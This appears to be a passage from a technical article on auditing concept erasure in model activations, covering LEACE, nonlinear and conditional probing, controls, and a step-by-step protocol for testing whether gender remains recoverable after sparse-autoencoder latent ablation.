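LEACE provides a useful baseline for measuring what remains after ablation. Suppose a fresh linear probe scores 75% on new biographies after a latent ablation and 52% after LEACE. The 52% is what a linear probe can score after an eraser has equalised the class averages on a limited sample, so the ablation has left a lot of information that linear erasure would have removed.

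The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to activations from four image models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. For each of 85 pairs of attributes, they tried to remove one and keep the other. A linear probe trained and tested on the eraser's own data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, new linear probes reached average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. For a strong signal, the squared difference that remains between the average activations with and without the attribute is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ is the number of examples used to fit the eraser.

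### What a nonlinear probe can still read

He and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same erased photographs to detect the attribute. The networks' average AUROCs were 0.863 to 0.903. Nearly all the remaining information was in a form that linear probes could not use.

The same happens with gender in language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran the *Bias in Bios* biographies through thirteen models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and took activations from the middle layer. They applied LEACE and then covariance matching, which removes the two directions in which variance differs most between women and men. Covariance matching would handle the earlier example, where the men lie near 0 and the women near 2 or −2. Yet a newly trained network with 128 hidden units still predicted gender with an accuracy 14.8 percentage points above the floor, the accuracy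 of always guessing the larger group.

For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the network scored only 0.3 points above the floor after the same two steps. So whether a nonlinear probe is needed depends on the attribute, and gender is one of the harder cases.

Avitan and colleagues' own method trains a nonlinear probe and edits each activation against it. To avoid damaging other information, such as profession, the method finds similar unedited activations and keeps only the part of the edit that follows the directions in which these neighbours vary. After eight rounds of edits, it trains the probe again, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. When the two linear steps were applied first, 60 rounds brought the gender probe down to 1.0 point above the floor.

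That figure is probably optimistic. Avitan and colleagues report the round with the least leakage on the test data, among those that do not harm the profession probe too much. Picking the best of many noisy measurements makes the leakage look smaller than it is. The test set has 2,400 examples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The network that guides the edits is larger than the one that measures the leakage, with 512 hidden units instead of 128, and a larger measuring network might find more leakage. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for a fixed type of probe and do not guarantee that gender is unrecoverable.

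A linear probe is still useful alongside a nonlinear one. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* also tested how well probes could detect patients' recorded race. After adversarial training, linear probes on averaged activations had accuracies of 0.316 to 0.323, while neural network probes ranged from 0.270 to 0.326. Guessing would score 0.20. A neural network can represent any linear probe, but training does not always find the best one, so an audit should try both and use whichever does better on validation data.

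### When profession gives gender away

A gender probe can succeed by detecting profession. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for everyone else is right 80% of the time. An ablation that preserves profession perfectly therefore can't push the best gender probe below 80% accuracy.

He and colleagues call this kind of inference imputation. For two professions and two genders, if $\beta$ is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, the highest AUROC that profession alone allows is

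$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2} .$$

In the example this is 0.80. Conditional leakage is whatever the activations reveal about gender beyond that, among people in the same profession. To measure it, one calculates the probe's AUROC within each profession $w$ and averages the results, weighted by the number of woman–man pairs:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\sum_w n_w^F\, n_w^M\, \mathrm{AUC}_w}{\sum_w n_w^F\, n_w^M} .$$

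A gender probe that scores above the imputation ceiling is evidence of conditional leakage, but leakage can also be present when the probe scores below it. In a study of 19,237 chest X-rays, He and colleagues tried to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping information about whether the patient had a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After LEACE, the best probe for the tube had an AUROC of 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886 set by the diagnosis alone. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, where a probe that also received the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.771.

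On the celebrity photographs, LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, depending on the image model. Leakage here is the amount by which the best probe's conditional AUROC exceeded 0.5. Probes that ignored the other attribute did about as well, with AUROCs only 0.003 higher on average. Most of the attribute pairs were weakly associated, so the linear test's main weakness on this data was that it could detect only linear signals. Conditioning mattered more for the X-rays, where the association was strong.

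Erasing gender from the whole population can also conflict with keeping profession. In the earlier sample, a score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for professors, regardless of gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Making these averages equal without narrowing the difference between the professions would require women to score 0.6 lower than men in the same profession. He and colleagues prove more generally that when two attributes are associated and activations keep a linear signal for one, linear probes can detect the other across the whole population or within at least one group defined by the first.

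Some methods create such an offset directly. Subtracting 0.6 from every woman's score would equalise the averages in this example but make gender readable within each profession, where it was not before. A method proposed for medical images makes a similar subtraction. When He and colleagues tested it, the conditional AUROC of neural-network probes rose by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original activations.

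A sample with the same number of women and men in each profession removes the conflict. It also makes the choice of latents more accurate, because in an unbalanced sample a latent for nursing gets a high attribution score for gender. But the test should still include probes within each profession. Suppose a direction is positive for female nurses and male professors and negative for everyone else. In a balanced sample, this direction doesn't predict gender on its own, but it does so perfectly when the profession is known.

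### Other layers and other ways of pooling

A probe's performance before an ablation is a poor predictor of how much of the attribute will remain afterward. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) tested linear erasure of a speaker's gender in speech recognition models. Probes on the original activations performed about equally well at layers 10 and 21, but probes trained after the erasure gave very different results at the two layers. Gender was easier to remove permanently in the final layers, where the models concentrated it in the first and last frames of the recording. Averaging over the frames did not reveal this difference.

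How a probe combines tokens can also reverse a conclusion. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* targeted the last token in its adversarial training. Linear probes for race on that token then scored 0.203, compared with 0.20 expected from guessing, but probes on activations averaged across tokens scored well above chance for both race and gender. When the training targeted the average instead, a linear probe still scored 0.308 on even the best version.

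Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal when an attribute survives ablation on only a few words, as when feature absorption causes the ablation to miss the gender information in "actress" in a long biography. Taking the highest token score preserves the signal but produces more false alarms from unrelated tokens. A probe trained on single tokens could identify which words still carry the attribute.

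Fresh probes at later layers check whether the attribute recovers downstream, which a test at the ablated layer cannot detect. *ESSI* also warns that later parts of the image generator, or the text prompt that guides it, can restore a concept after the edit has passed the probe test. In a language model, the researcher has to run the remaining layers on the ablated activations and train a new probe at each layer tested, because a probe copied from the unedited model would again be a fixed probe.

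### Controls

The test data must be separate from the data used to choose the latents and train the probe. A linear probe on 512 coordinates can usually fit any labelling of up to 513 examples perfectly, even a random one, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the attribute remains. No person's data should appear in both the training and test sets. He and colleagues divided the photographs by identity and the X-rays by patient. They also trained the eraser and the probes on different people, so that quirks of the eraser's sample could not inflate the probes' accuracy.

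To find out how high a probe can score by luck, the researcher shuffles the gender labels at random, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this many times. He et al. used such a test to decide how far above 0.5 a conditional AUROC had to be to count as leakage. The margin was 0.023 for the photographs and 0.0785 for the X-rays, where one group was small, so an X-ray result of 0.57 would not have counted. When profession and gender are associated, the researcher should shuffle gender within each profession to preserve the association.

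Ablating the same number of random latents shows how much of a change comes merely from disturbing the activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* and *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) both use this control. The second study also ablated random coordinates of the image model's own activations, but it measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, which reflects reliance on the attribute rather than whether a probe can still detect it. On CelebA, ablating selected latents raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11% at the best layers.

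The random latents ablated as a control should be about as active as the chosen ones. Most latents in a wide SAE are inactive on any given text, so ablating twenty at random would change almost nothing and make any other ablation look effective by comparison. The comparison also needs new probes trained after the random ablation, since a fixed probe can lose accuracy just because the activations changed.

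Each score should also be compared with the right floor, which is 50% when the sample has equal numbers of women and men, and the larger group's share otherwise. The profession-only ceiling is a separate reference. A probe on the unablated activations should succeed, because one that fails there can't be used to assess the ablation.

### Tests that ablate latents

Tests of SAE latents usually leave the probe unchanged. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) ran a "concept deletion" experiment on three image models. For each SAE, they trained a linear probe to sort images into 100 classes from the latents' activations. They then zeroed the 1 to 32 latents with the largest probe weights for a class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. They do not describe retraining the probe.

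With a hundred classes, a fixed probe can exaggerate how much an ablation removes even more than with two. An image is classified correctly only if its own class gets the highest score. Suppose the score for "goldfish" is 5 on goldfish images and 0 on others, and the strongest competing class scores 3 on goldfish images. Ignoring noise, an ablation that lowers the goldfish score by 2.5 on goldfish images reduces accuracy on them from 100% to zero, even though the score is still 2.5 higher on those images than on others.

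The ablations were meant to check a measure of whether each latent responds to a coherent set of images. SAEs that scored better on this measure also showed larger drops in accuracy when only a few latents were zeroed. With one latent zeroed, the correlation across 18 SAEs was between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the image model. This supports a link between coherent latents and targeted effects, but it does not measure what remains of the attribute, partly because the probe takes only the latents as input and not the reconstruction error.

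*AudioSAE* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It ranked latents in a speech model by their importance to a classifier, then trained new classifiers on activations reconstructed by the SAE. For two-class tasks, including speaker gender, between about 10 and 150 of the 6,144 latents held most of the information the task needed, but removing that information completely took around 2,000. The published removal curve is for accent, a five-class task, so gender might need fewer.

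*AudioSAE*'s description suggests that it trained a new classifier after each suppression. If so, its result is direct evidence that erasing an attribute can require suppressing many more latents than are needed to read it. The number required may be higher still for ablations that keep the reconstruction error, because these classifiers never received that error.

No one seems to have published an experiment that ablates a language model's SAE latents for gender and then trains a fresh probe. Studies of language models have instead used fixed probes, measured how much a classifier relies on gender, or erased gender with supervised methods. It is therefore unknown how much gender information a fresh probe could recover after an ablation like SHIFT.

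### Absence and use

A probe can fail even when the attribute is still present. Its training may have stopped too early, its design may not suit the way the activations encode gender, or the test set may be too small. With 10,000 test examples, an accuracy of 51% is only two standard errors above chance. With 400, accuracy has to reach 55% to be equally strong evidence.

The attribute may also keep affecting decisions even when a linear probe can barely detect it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of cues in image classifiers, gives three possible reasons: the cue's effect may be nonlinear, it may lie in other units, or later computation may have already incorporated it. Chance-level accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using the attribute.

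A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. The oracle classifier in the professor-and-nurse experiment ignored gender even though its input contained all the original cues. Testing for use requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares three such changes: ablating the latents that contribute most to a probe, ablating those to which the model's output is most sensitive, and ablating random ones. If ablating the probe's top latents affects the output no more than ablating random ones, the probe has probably detected information that the model does not use for that task.

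### An audit protocol

The steps below are for an ablation of gender that should preserve profession. They apply to other attributes with the obvious substitutions.

1. **State the claim.** Decide whether the ablation should stop a particular classifier from relying on gender, hide gender from linear probes or hide it from any practical probe. Name the layers, token positions and averages to which the claim applies.

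2. **Split the people.** Use one group to choose the latents, a second to train the probes, a third to tune them and a fourth for the final test. Balance gender within each profession in the last three. The smallest combination, such as male nurses, will limit the size of the sample. Calculate the smallest leakage that the test could detect, and collect more data if that is too large.

3. **Measure the starting point.** Train linear and nonlinear gender probes on the original activations, as well as a profession probe. Record the floor and the AUROC that profession alone would allow.

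4. **Apply the exact ablation.** Keep the reconstruction error if the deployed system will keep it. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and save the results at the ablated layer, at several later layers and at the point where the final classifier reads them. For each, save the last token, the average over tokens and, if storage allows, the individual tokens.

5. **Test the old probe.** Report its accuracy with the old threshold, its accuracy with a new threshold chosen on the tuning data, and its AUROC. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the edit has reversed the signal.

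6. **Train fresh probes.** At each saved location, train a logistic regression and at least two neural networks of different sizes, each from several random starts. Choose between them on the tuning data, then use the test data once. Repeat the comparison within each profession, and report each profession's result as well as the average.

7. **Run the controls.** Repeat step 6 with random latents of similar activity, with labels shuffled within each profession, and with LEACE fitted on the data used to choose the latents. The random latents need several draws. If fresh linear probes recover much more gender after the latent ablation than after LEACE, the ablation has left differences between the averages that a supervised method can remove.

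8. **Vary the ablation.** Zero 5, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents and plot the fresh probes' scores against the number. If the scores level off above the floor, test the reconstruction error separately.

9. **Measure reliance and damage separately.** Compare the deployed classifier's accuracy on men and women in each profession. Test the profession probe again, and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text.

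10. **Report the result with its limits.** Give the fresh probes' accuracy and AUROC with confidence intervals that resample people, alongside the values before the ablation. If no probe beats chance, state the largest leakage that the data cannot rule out, the types of probe tested and the locations they read.
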